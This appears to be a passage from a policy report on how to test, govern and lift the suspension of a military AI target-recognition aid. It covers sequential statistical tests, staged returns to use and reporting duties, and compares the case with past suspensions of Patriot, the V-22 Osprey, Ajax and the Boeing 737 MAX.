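One of the aid's 11 checked flags in towns was wrong. If testers keep the same version and count those flags, they need 473 flags with only one error, so the next 462 must all be correct. That takes 47 days, until 29 June, so the suspension will have to be extended at the review on 13 June. Starting a new 30-day test without the first 11 flags would leave out the error that counted against the aid, though the programme manager might prefer it.

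Waiting does some harm if the aid is good. Over 47 days, an aid with a 0.5% error rate would have caused about one fewer harmful error in towns than the fallback, while an aid with a 10% error rate would have caused about eight more.

Testers must choose the length of the test before they start. If they plan for 299 flags, see an error, and then extend the test to 473 flags with one error allowed, an aid with a 1% error rate has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If they are also willing to extend it to 628, the chance is 9.3%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), on certifying AI agents, warns that ordinary certificates are not valid if a team monitors the results and stops when the number looks good.

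More units could shorten the test. With 20 units there would be 200 town flags a day, so 462 would take three days if there were enough checkers. If the checkers can examine only ten a day, drawing those ten at random from many towns adds variety, which helps because ten flags on one parked truck are hardly more informative than one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find cases where a flawless record justifies less confidence than one with some failures. Presumably this is because a long clean run can mean that the test keeps repeating the same easy case, while isolated failures suggest that the results vary.

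### Judging the flags one at a time

A sequential test lets testers decide after every flag whether to accept the aid, reject it or keep testing. The statistician Abraham Wald set out the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. In his sequential probability ratio test, testers choose an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, then keep a running score of how much better the unacceptable rate explains the results than the acceptable one does.

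Take 0.2% as the good rate and 1% as the bad one, with a 5% risk of each wrong decision. The score starts at zero and changes with each flag:

- A correct flag adds ln(0.99/0.998), or about −0.00805.
- A wrong flag adds ln(0.01/0.002), or about +1.609.

Testers accept the aid when the score falls to ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.944, and reject it when the score reaches +2.944. If there are no errors, they accept it after 366 flags (2.944/0.00805, rounded up). Each error adds about 200 flags, because 1.609/0.00805 correct flags are needed to offset it. Testers reject the aid if it makes two errors in the first 36 flags or three in the first 237.

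Collecting 366 flags takes a week longer than collecting the 299 for the no-error test, but a single error no longer ends the test. An aid with a 0.5% error rate now passes about 54% of the time instead of 22%. One with a 0.2% rate nearly always passes, after about 570 flags on average. A fixed-length test with the same two risks would need 913 flags and allow four errors. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same two risks needs fewer flags on average when the true error rate is one of the two chosen.

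One drawback of this method for a suspended system is that nobody knows in advance when the test will end. It can take a long time if the aid's error rate falls between the good and bad rates (about 800 flags on average at 0.5%). Officials can set a maximum, say 1,000 flags, and treat an undecided test as a failure. The length of the test also depends heavily on the choice of the good rate. With a good rate of 0.5% and a bad rate of 1%, testers would need 585 clean flags, and each error would add about 138. Testers and the programme should therefore agree on both rates before the first flag.

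### Why a repaired model starts again

When the aid fails, its developers will probably retrain it on town video. Flags the old version got right should not count towards the new version's total, even if the developers ask for credit, because they came from a different model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the same reason for requiring some road testing of every new version of a self-driving car's software. Retraining can also change the aid's behaviour in open terrain, so the new version needs 299 clean flags there too, which takes another 15 days at 20 flags a day. The authority could let units use the old version in open terrain in the meantime.

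Restarting the count from zero after a repair may be too lenient. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, examined a reactor protection system that had to show, with 99% confidence, at most one failure per thousand demands. They calculated that the first test needed 4,602 demands without a failure. If the software failed on the 1,000th demand and engineers repaired it, the next test would need 5,635, because an early failure suggests poor work or a hard problem. If it failed on the last demand, the next test would need only 2,033. By the same reasoning, the repaired aid would need about 462 town flags without a failure instead of 299, because the previous version failed on the eleventh.

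Littlewood and Wright argue that developers can't be sure a new version is better just because they removed a fault, since nobody knows how much that fault contributed to the failure rate and the repair can introduce a worse one. They add that a system allowed to repeat the same test indefinitely will eventually pass. An aid that is wrong exactly 1% of the time would need about 1,900 flags on average to get 299 correct in a row, which would take roughly six months at ten flags a day.

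The retest must also use new video rather than the video that exposed the fault. The Pentagon's manual requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that developers never see.

Old evidence can sometimes count in part after conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer conditions are no worse, so 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Reusing evidence this way can't help the aid in towns, which are probably harder than open terrain. It could help later if the aid passes in a crowded city and a unit wants to use it in a quiet village.

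A record of safe operation in one place is weaker evidence of safety in another than it looks. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and an assessor who is 80% confident that it is safer in a second city. The car still needs another 69 million miles to support a very demanding safety claim for the second city.

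### Who decides, and what the record contains

The Pentagon's manual covers testing in detail but contains no procedure for returning a suspended system to use. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. The Pentagon could fill these gaps soon, since it plans to revise its weapon testing policies by the end of 2026, according to GAO, the congressional audit office.

The official who suspended the aid knows best what was missing, but may defend the original decision or give in to colleagues who have complained for weeks about losing the aid. It would be better to divide the work of lifting the suspension. The suspending official states in writing whether each condition in the order has been met, the test office examines the results, and the risk owner signs. If the risk owner accepted the insufficient evidence in the first place, someone more senior should sign instead.

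The test office may not have time for this. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that after large staff cuts in 2025, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reported that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes in one fast-track acquisition route. A tester from another service who has no stake in the programme could review the aid's results instead.

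Reviewers who disagree should record which claim they doubt and what they expect to go wrong. A reviewer who writes only "I have concerns about towns" is protected from blame but gives others nothing to test. The reviewer could instead note that 250 of the 299 flags came from daylight and predict that the error rate will exceed 1% after dusk, which checkers can test. The dissent should go to whoever signs, and officials should reread it before they relax each restriction. Written dissent can make people defensive, and some reviewers may object to everything to avoid blame. Asking for a prediction that could prove wrong discourages such blanket objections.

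### Returning in stages

A passed shadow test supports a cautious return, since it leaves the analysts' behaviour untested. The V-22 tiltrotor aircraft also returned from a grounding with restrictions. For the aid, the stages might be:

| Permitted use | Evidence needed to relax it |
|---|---|
| Open terrain only, with software hiding all flags from towns | A passed shadow test in towns by day |
| One unit in towns by day, with a second source for every flag | 200 checked flags without an alarm, and analysts catching at least 80% of inserted wrong flags |
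| All units in towns by day, with a second source only before an analyst nominates a target | A passed shadow test in towns at night |
| Towns by day and night, with random checks | None |

Each restriction ends when the missing evidence has been collected. If restrictions ended on a set date, a unit that collected no evidence would get the same freedom as one that did. If an alarm goes off, use returns to the previous stage without a new hearing. The Pentagon's manual requires testers to support ways of reverting to earlier versions or safer modes, but reverting to an earlier version doesn't help if that version is the one under suspension.

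When a system returns to use in stages, analysts who move between units have to learn different rules, and an intermediate stage can become permanent because everyone has got used to it. Each restriction therefore needs a named person who must either collect the evidence to remove it or explain why it should stay.

### Suspensions that never end, and those that end too soon

A suspension can continue even if nobody wants it to. The programme may run out of money for checkers, or the named manager may move to another post. If the supplier releases a new model every month, each one is replaced before a 47-day test can finish, so the authority has to freeze one version for testing, even though a newer one may be better. There is little research on what usually happens. In medicine, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited direct evidence of how organisations retire models.

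Other suspensions end early because somebody powerful needs the system. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that American forces made 13,000 strikes in the 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, and used AI to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A 47-day retest would have taken longer than the campaign. A commander will press for the system's return in such a case, and may be right if the fallback cannot keep up. A Pentagon board can also waive testing requirements not set by statute, and a rule requires the Pentagon to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release.

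Officials can recognise an unsupported return to use by comparing the lifting order with the suspension order. If the lifting order lists none of the evidence that the suspension order required, only the pressure to use the system has changed. Officials should then record the decision as a waiver, so that the system does not appear to have passed the missing tests.

### Time limits, withdrawal and outside reporting

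An expiry date works better on the permission to return a system to use than on the suspension itself. Returning the system automatically when a suspension expired would be the simplest remedy for delay but probably the worst, because a programme could get its system back by doing nothing. Permission for each stage of the return could instead lapse after 90 days unless officials renewed it, which would force someone to look at the checks. However, a unit could lose a useful system in the middle of an operation because a signature was late, or officials might renew every permission automatically to avoid this.

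A milder option is a forced review every 30 days. The responsible official would have to report how many flags the checkers had examined and then lift the suspension, extend it for a named test, or withdraw the system. This would take little work and would show when a test has stalled. But an official could keep extending the suspension with the same justification, so a third extension without new results should require approval from someone more senior.

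Automatic withdrawal puts more pressure on the programme. If the programme has not met the conditions after, say, 180 days, the aid permanently loses its operational authority in towns, and the programme has to apply again as if for a new system. Ten flags a day for 180 days gives 1,800 flags, enough for even the longest test described here and for a second attempt after a repair. The withdrawal should cover only the use that lacks evidence, so authority for use in open terrain would be unaffected. American drug regulators have a weaker version of this rule, under which they may make an application inactive after a year on hold.

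One objection to withdrawing a suspended system at a deadline is that people who dislike the system could end it by denying it the money or people needed to test it. The deadline could be extended when the authority delays the test, but a programme would then have a reason to blame every delay on the authority, so an independent official should decide who caused a delay. Withdrawal also removes an option that a unit might want in an emergency, although a commander could still ask for a waiver.

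Reporting to people outside the department makes both kinds of failure harder to hide. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) already has to publish a yearly summary of its work, most recently the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It could add lists of the AI systems suspended for more than 90 days and of those returned to use under a waiver. A yearly report is too slow to shorten a particular suspension, but it would show legislators which programmes keep missing their dates.

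Such a list might not reach the public. Senator Warren's office (2026) complained in a letter that the department had withheld unclassified test reports on major weapons without a clear justification. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learns that the aid is suspended in towns knows to hide its tanks there. The department could publish the number and length of suspensions and give the details to cleared committee staff. Officials might also avoid the list by informally asking units to stop using a system, without signing an order. The reporting duty should therefore cover any stop longer than a week, whatever the department calls it.

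## Military and aviation suspensions compared

No armed force appears to have published a full account of suspending an AI system because its test evidence was insufficient. The nearest comparisons are an air defence system, an aircraft, an armoured vehicle and an airliner whose use officials stopped or limited after people had died or fallen ill. Recent problems with drone boats and command software involve more similar technology, but much less about them is public. The cases can be compared by what officials knew, what they did not yet know, who ordered what, how long the order lasted, and what had changed when use resumed.

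### Patriot air defence, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its software classifies each object on the radar by its flight path and other features. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who has worked on the system since the 1970s, describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode a soldier must authorise every shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a soldier stops it. Patriot is the closest precedent for the recognition aid, because its worst errors were also misidentifications.

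At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many contributing causes. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, far more broadly than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's transponder, which identifies an aircraft as friendly when a radar queries it, had a fault that the crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler identification signal used by all coalition aircraft, and most of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

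The inquiry thought that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the soldiers had waited. It estimated that they had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. Either way, they followed their rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence.

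The US Army had ample evidence that Patriot batteries might fire on friendly aircraft, but the crews had not received it. UPI (2003) describes a 1988 exercise in which batteries "fired on" half of the friendly aircraft that strayed into their zones while jamming blocked identification signals, compared with 6% when identification worked. A 1993 test also produced unacceptable numbers of simulated friendly losses. A 1995 simulation study found that waiting 60 seconds before firing would prevent 86% of such losses without letting any more enemy aircraft through. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that the software misclassified objects, but Hawley explains that developers did not fully correct the problem and that crews' training did not cover it.

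### The limits between the two losses

After the Tornado's loss, a British commander, Group Captain Simon Dobb, announced that the Americans had re-evaluated Patriot's rules of engagement. He assured his crews "categorically" that there was no danger of another accidental engagement, UPI reported. According to Hawley, the change was to put the launchers on standby. Batteries could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted another check before each shot.

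On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf, and the pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Nobody was hurt. It isn't clear whether the standby order had taken effect by then. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

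Accounts of this second loss differ. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing fire at the battalion's command post told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and detected the F/A-18 instead.

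According to US Central Command's simpler summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley, who had read documents from the boards of inquiry, explains how they made this mistake, which the summary does not. His version is therefore probably the better guide to how the limit failed, though the full reports are classified.

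By his account, the standby order put a person between the software and the launcher, but it relied on that person to remember which mode every battery was in. The officer took "ready" to mean "prepare", but the machine processed it as a command to fire. The second look also added little information. Central Command found that each report of a missile made the operators more confident in the others, although all the reports were wrong. Ten flags on one parked truck give testers false confidence in the same way.

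A narrower restriction would probably have failed too, because restricting a suspect system by target type doesn't work when that system classifies the targets. Patriot's assigned task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could fire at anti-radiation missiles only in self-defence. Commanders could have limited it to ballistic missiles. That would have saved the Tornado but not the F/A-18, which the software had classified as a ballistic missile.

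### Whether Patriot should have stopped firing

Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, told the Los Angeles Times that the military should have stood the system down after the first loss until it knew the cause. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon operational testing, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft when no Iraqi aircraft had taken off during the war.

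The argument against suspending Patriot completely is that it was also stopping missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of those engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. Commanders feared chemical warheads, and the board's summary mentions no other system that could have taken over. Deciding whether to suspend Patriot is therefore much harder than deciding whether to suspend the recognition aid, whose analysts can go back to searching by eye.

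The error rate also depends on the denominator. American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. A pilot might accept the second figure, but an officer about to approve a launch needs the first, because it is the share of engagements that were mistakes. By the first measure, the recognition aid does worse in towns, because civilian vehicles greatly outnumber military ones there.

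After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from Air Force controllers. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for such approval to be practical, so in Hawley's view the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar limits were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* also mentions a ban on fully automatic launcher modes, apparently from the same period. On Hawley's account, such a ban ten days earlier might well have saved the F/A-18.

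The inquiries were slow, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. It decided not to discipline anyone, although Hawley recalls that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers to ready status.

The Army then changed the software, the training and the chain of command for firing. When it tested the new software in 2006, errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley, who took part in the evaluation. Those who asked to release the software to units nevertheless mostly ignored the problems with crews' performance and training.

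### The V-22 Osprey, from 2023

On 29 November 2023 a US Air Force V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, crashed off Yakushima in Japan, killing all eight people on board. A week later Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which manages the aircraft for all the services, grounded the whole fleet. NAVAIR (2024) attributes the grounding to a preliminary finding that a component had failed. According to CBS News' *Military lifts Osprey's grounding months after latest fatal crashes*, officials acted quickly because they had never seen the part fail in that way. Some Marine squadrons in the Middle East and Africa received exemptions because their missions depended on the aircraft.

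*How the Osprey grounding affected a Marine unit in the Indo-Pacific* (Loewenson, 2024) reports that a deployed unit could still carry out its missions without Ospreys, but with more difficulty. After more than 90 days without flying, crews faced between 30 days and several months of retraining, because flying out of practice is dangerous. Analysts who have spent months without the recognition aid would similarly need time to relearn its weaknesses before relying on it again.

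NAVAIR lifted the V-22 grounding on 8 March 2024, after 93 days. The programme manager, Colonel Brian Taylor, told reporters that NAVAIR knew by then which component had failed and how, but not why (Rosenberg, 2024, *NAVAIR clears V-22s for return to flight*). The services added inspections and changed some emergency procedures. They also kept the aircraft within 30 minutes of an airfield (Breaking Defense, 2024).

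There is a reasonable argument for returning an aircraft to service in that state. If engineers know how a part fails, they can look for early signs, and a crew that stays near a runway may be able to land before the part fails. But if engineers don't know why it fails, they can't be sure which aircraft have a defective part. James Comer, who chaired the House Oversight Committee, objected that the Pentagon had lifted the grounding before answering the committee's questions about safety.

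### The second Osprey pause

On 20 November 2024, an Osprey had another mechanical failure during training at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico. Early findings pointed to weak metal like that in the Japan crash, though reportedly in a different part (The Aviationist, *Pentagon Pauses Once Again V-22 Osprey Flight Operations*, 2024). NAVAIR recommended pausing flights of all variants 16 days later, on 6 December (*Ospreys Cleared to Fly Again, But Problematic Gearbox Gets More Scrutiny*, 2024).

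Because this was a recommendation, each service decided how to respond. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command stopped all its Osprey training flights. The Marine Corps, which has most of the fleet, stopped only non-essential flights, at first for 96 hours, as *Air Force Osprey Parts Failure Triggers Another Military-Wide Flight Pause* (2024) reports. The Air Force command's spokeswoman said it wanted to understand the incident "before we accept risk with unknown variables". She clearly gave missing evidence as a reason for the suspension, although a broken part had prompted it.

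The pause lasted 14 days. On 20 December NAVAIR told units to check the flight hours on each proprotor gearbox, which carries power from the engine to the rotor. According to NAVAIR (2024), aircraft whose gearboxes had passed a secret threshold of hours could fly under the March limits. Those with newer gearboxes had to follow extra limits until they passed the threshold or received an upgrade.

A gear made from flawed metal presumably tends to crack early, so one that has survived many hours is less likely to be flawed and can be trusted more than a newer one. Officials could therefore restrict aircraft individually, using records they already had. Hours of use don't distinguish safer copies of software in the same way. Every copy of the recognition aid's version 4.2 contains the same model, so a laptop that has run it for a year is no safer than one that installed it yesterday.

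### Limits that outlast the grounding

The flight limits have lasted far longer than either stop. In June 2024 NAVAIR's commander told Congress that he would not certify unrestricted flight until he was satisfied that the safety issues had been dealt with, probably in mid-2025. In September 2025 the Navy and Air Force fleets were still under the 30-minute limit, which officials then hoped to lift in 2026 (Janes). Defense Daily's *V-22s to Resume Restriction-Free Flight a Year Later Than Initially Projected* (2026) gives a newer date of December 2027. If that date holds, the restrictions will have lasted about 45 months, roughly 15 times as long as the grounding.

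Even this date looks optimistic for the whole fleet. The lasting remedy is a gearbox made from purer steel, and the services have received 12 a month since they began installing them in January 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix* (2026). The three services had 429 Ospreys in June 2025, each with two gearboxes to replace, so replacing them all at that rate would take about six years. The work would then finish closer to the January 2033 date given for the Marine fleet in Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades*. In the meantime, the services are buying sensors that detect vibration from a deteriorating gearbox before it fails (Shephard's *V-22 Osprey safety upgrade moves towards wider fleet installation*).

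Later audits found that the programme had known about many of the aircraft's problems for years. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) counted 34 known risks to the aircraft's systems that the programme had not fully dealt with. The median age of these risks was about nine years, excluding six that apply to all military aircraft, such as bird strikes. NAVAIR's review, released the same day, found that the aircraft's cumulative risk had been growing since it entered service (Newsday). The flaw in the gear metal dates from 2006, but the programme office formally assessed its risk only in March 2024, the month the fleet returned to flight, according to The Cipher Brief's *New Reports Reveal Years of Unaddressed Osprey Safety Risks*.

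Information had also failed to reach the crews. *Osprey Aircraft*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Moldafsky, 2026), cites the Air Force investigation's finding that the programme office had not passed on its earlier assessments of gearbox risks. The services therefore had less chance to change their guidance and training before the crash. The Pentagon accepted GAO's five recommendations, but all were still open in July 2026.

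It is hard to tell whether the flight limits have prevented deaths. GAO found that serious accidents were between 36% and 88% more frequent in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 than the services' earlier averages, but that period includes the crash in Japan and only about seven months of restricted flying. There were no fatal Osprey crashes from March 2024 to February 2026. Ospreys had ten fatal crashes between 2007 and the end of 2023, or about 0.6 a year. At that rate, the chance of 23 months without one would be roughly one in three even if the limits did nothing. At the rate of 2022 and 2023, which had four fatal crashes, it would be about 2%. The recent record is therefore encouraging when compared with those two years, but nearly meaningless when compared with the whole period since 2007. Restricted aircraft may also have flown less.

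Defense One (2026) reported in February that the Navy had told Congress of another cracked gearbox. Finding the crack could mean that closer monitoring works, but it also shows that the fault was still in the fleet two years after the return to service.

### Ajax, 2020 to 2026

Ajax is a British armoured reconnaissance vehicle made by General Dynamics. Its noise and vibration have harmed the soldiers inside it. The defence ministry paused trials in November 2020 after crews reported hearing problems, resumed them in March 2021 with limits on speed and on time in the vehicle, and stopped them again in June.

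The ministry's safety director, David King, reviewed the affair later that year. An Army safety notice had restricted the vehicle's use because of vibration in December 2018, nearly two years before the first pause. King concluded that the Army had tacitly expected soldiers to put up with such discomfort and had not believed it was harming them. After changes to the vehicle and to crews' equipment, trials resumed in stages, and on 6 November 2025 the ministry declared the first Ajax vehicles ready for operations.

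Sixteen days later, about 30 soldiers fell ill during an exercise. The minister for defence readiness, Luke Pollard, ordered a two-week halt to training with the vehicle. In December, after another soldier reported symptoms, he also stopped the remaining trials. The pause lasted much longer than planned, but by the time of a defence vehicle show in 2026, soldiers were using Ajax again as part of a gradual return, and the manufacturer believed that ten months of work had dealt with the problems (Shephard). A manufacturer's belief is weak grounds for a return, so the case for resuming use depends heavily on the Army's own measurements.

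Pollard's intervention shows that a minister can act within days when people are visibly ill. But nearly two years passed between a safety notice about Ajax and the first pause, even though Ajax harms its own users, who notice their symptoms and can report them to a doctor. Officials can rely even less on complaints about the recognition aid, because it mostly endangers people outside the army.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019

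On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Investigators established that flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from one sensor. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after take-off, killing 157 people, and at first nobody knew whether MCAS had done the same thing.

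China grounded the aircraft on 11 March because two new aircraft of the same model had crashed shortly after take-off. Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. The British regulator said it was stopping flights as a precaution because it did not have enough information from the flight recorder. On the same day Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said that the agency's review had found no systemic performance problem and no basis for a grounding, and that no other regulator had supplied data to justify one.

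Both regulators lacked the recorder data, and they drew opposite conclusions from its absence. The argument for grounding was that modern airliners crash so rarely that two similar losses of a new model within five months already suggested a common cause. Passengers could take other aircraft, and losing money on a mistaken grounding was better than risking another 150 deaths by waiting. The FAA argued that crashes can look alike but have different causes. A regulator that grounds aircraft on resemblance alone may have trouble specifying when to lift the grounding, and will face pressure to do the same after every pair of accidents. The FAA had also issued a directive in November 2018 telling pilots how to respond if the nose kept dropping.

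On 13 March the FAA grounded the aircraft too. More precise satellite tracking had shown that the two flights moved in very similar ways, and evidence from the wreckage supported the link. The agency had asked for this data, and it arrived within three days of the crash.

The FAA's case was weaker than it sounded because the agency already had adverse evidence. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The US transportation department's inspector general later found that after the second crash, one FAA engineer had made a preliminary estimate of a 25% chance of another within 60 days. Managers preferred to wait for better data. If that estimate was right, keeping the whole fleet flying for two more days would have carried about a 1% chance of another crash. The actual risk was lower because much of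 the fleet was already grounded. By the same measure, the four months of flying between the crashes carried far more risk than the two-day delay.

The American grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months. Before lifting it on 18 November 2020, the FAA required new pilot training and new software that compares readings from two sensors and can push the nose down only once per event. Other regulators decided separately. The European Union allowed flights again in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. Regulators had grounded the aircraft on little evidence, but all of them waited for a redesign before allowing it to fly again.

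### Drone boats and military software, 2025 and 2026

The US Navy's drone-boat accidents off California in summer 2025 happened during tests, before the boats entered regular service. Reuters reported in August that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of the control software.

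Pausing a contract is an imprecise way to suspend an AI system. It stops payments and work under one agreement, but other boats may keep running the same or similar software. It can also stop the work of the engineers who would have found the fault. The Pentagon did not announce what L3Harris had to demonstrate before work could resume, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pause was a suspension or an unannounced withdrawal.

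The US Army had a different kind of evidence gap in its Next Generation Command and Control network, a prototype that gives commanders shared data and AI tools. A team of companies led by Anduril built it. In a September 2025 memo, the Army's chief technology officer for the network warned that the Army could not control who saw which data, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. He told colleagues to treat the system as very high risk. No one had reported a breach. After the memo leaked in October, the Army said the warning was part of its normal process for finding and fixing weaknesses, and Anduril called it outdated.

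Trials continued, which may have been reasonable for a prototype if the Army kept sensitive data off it and fixed the faults quickly, as it said it had. The memo still shows that an official can find serious gaps before anyone is harmed, and that soldiers can be using software whose owner cannot say who has access to what.

In April 2025 the Army blocked access to NIPRGPT, an experimental Air Force chatbot, on its networks over concerns about cybersecurity and data handling. Like the later order against Anthropic's models, this decision was not based on a test of accuracy.

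### The cases side by side

| Case | What officials lacked | Who ordered what | How long it lasted | What changed before use resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot after the Tornado, 2003 | A reliable way to tell friendly aircraft from missiles | Commanders put launchers on standby | About ten days, until the second loss | Use never fully stopped |
| Patriot after the F/A-18, 2003 | The same | The Air Force took over authority to fire | Similar limits in force in 2017 | New training and software, with old errors recurring in tests |
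| V-22, December 2023 | The reason a known part failed | NAVAIR grounded the fleet, with some exemptions | 93 days | Inspections, new procedures and flight limits |
| V-22, December 2024 | An explanation of a new failure | NAVAIR recommended a pause and each service set its own | 14 days | A check of gearbox hours and extra limits for newer ones |
| Ajax, November 2025 | The reason soldiers fell ill in a vehicle declared ready | A minister stopped training, then trials | About ten months | Work by the manufacturer and a gradual return |
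| 737 MAX, March 2019 | Data linking two crashes | National regulators grounded it between 11 and 13 March | 20 months in the United States | New software and pilot training |
| Drone boats, 2025 | Reliable control software | The Defense Innovation Unit paused one contract | Indefinite | Nothing announced |
| Army command network, 2025 | Proof that the software was secure | An Army technology officer issued a warning | No suspension | Fixes during continued trials |

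These cases show what can happen under a restriction, but not how often it happens or what is typical. The single F/A-18 case shows that a limit can fail because people misunderstand a launcher's status, and the Osprey case shows that a temporary restriction can last for years.

Only one of the eight measures, the Patriot standby order, is publicly known to have been followed by another death from the same kind of fault. Even if the eight were a random sample, one failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 47%. They are far from random, since most became public because people died, legislators held hearings or somebody leaked a memo. A system that an office quietly stopped, tested for a week and returned to use would leave no such public record. Neither would a system that stayed in use on thin evidence and worked well, and without cases of that kind nobody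 can say how often a suspension is unnecessary.

The cases are also a limited guide to the recognition aid because, in all of them except the Army network, which nobody suspended, officials acted after something had visibly gone wrong. The British grounding of the 737 MAX comes closest to a suspension for missing evidence, but it followed two crashes that killed 346 people. None of the cases shows what happens when an authority suspends a system that has never been seen to fail.
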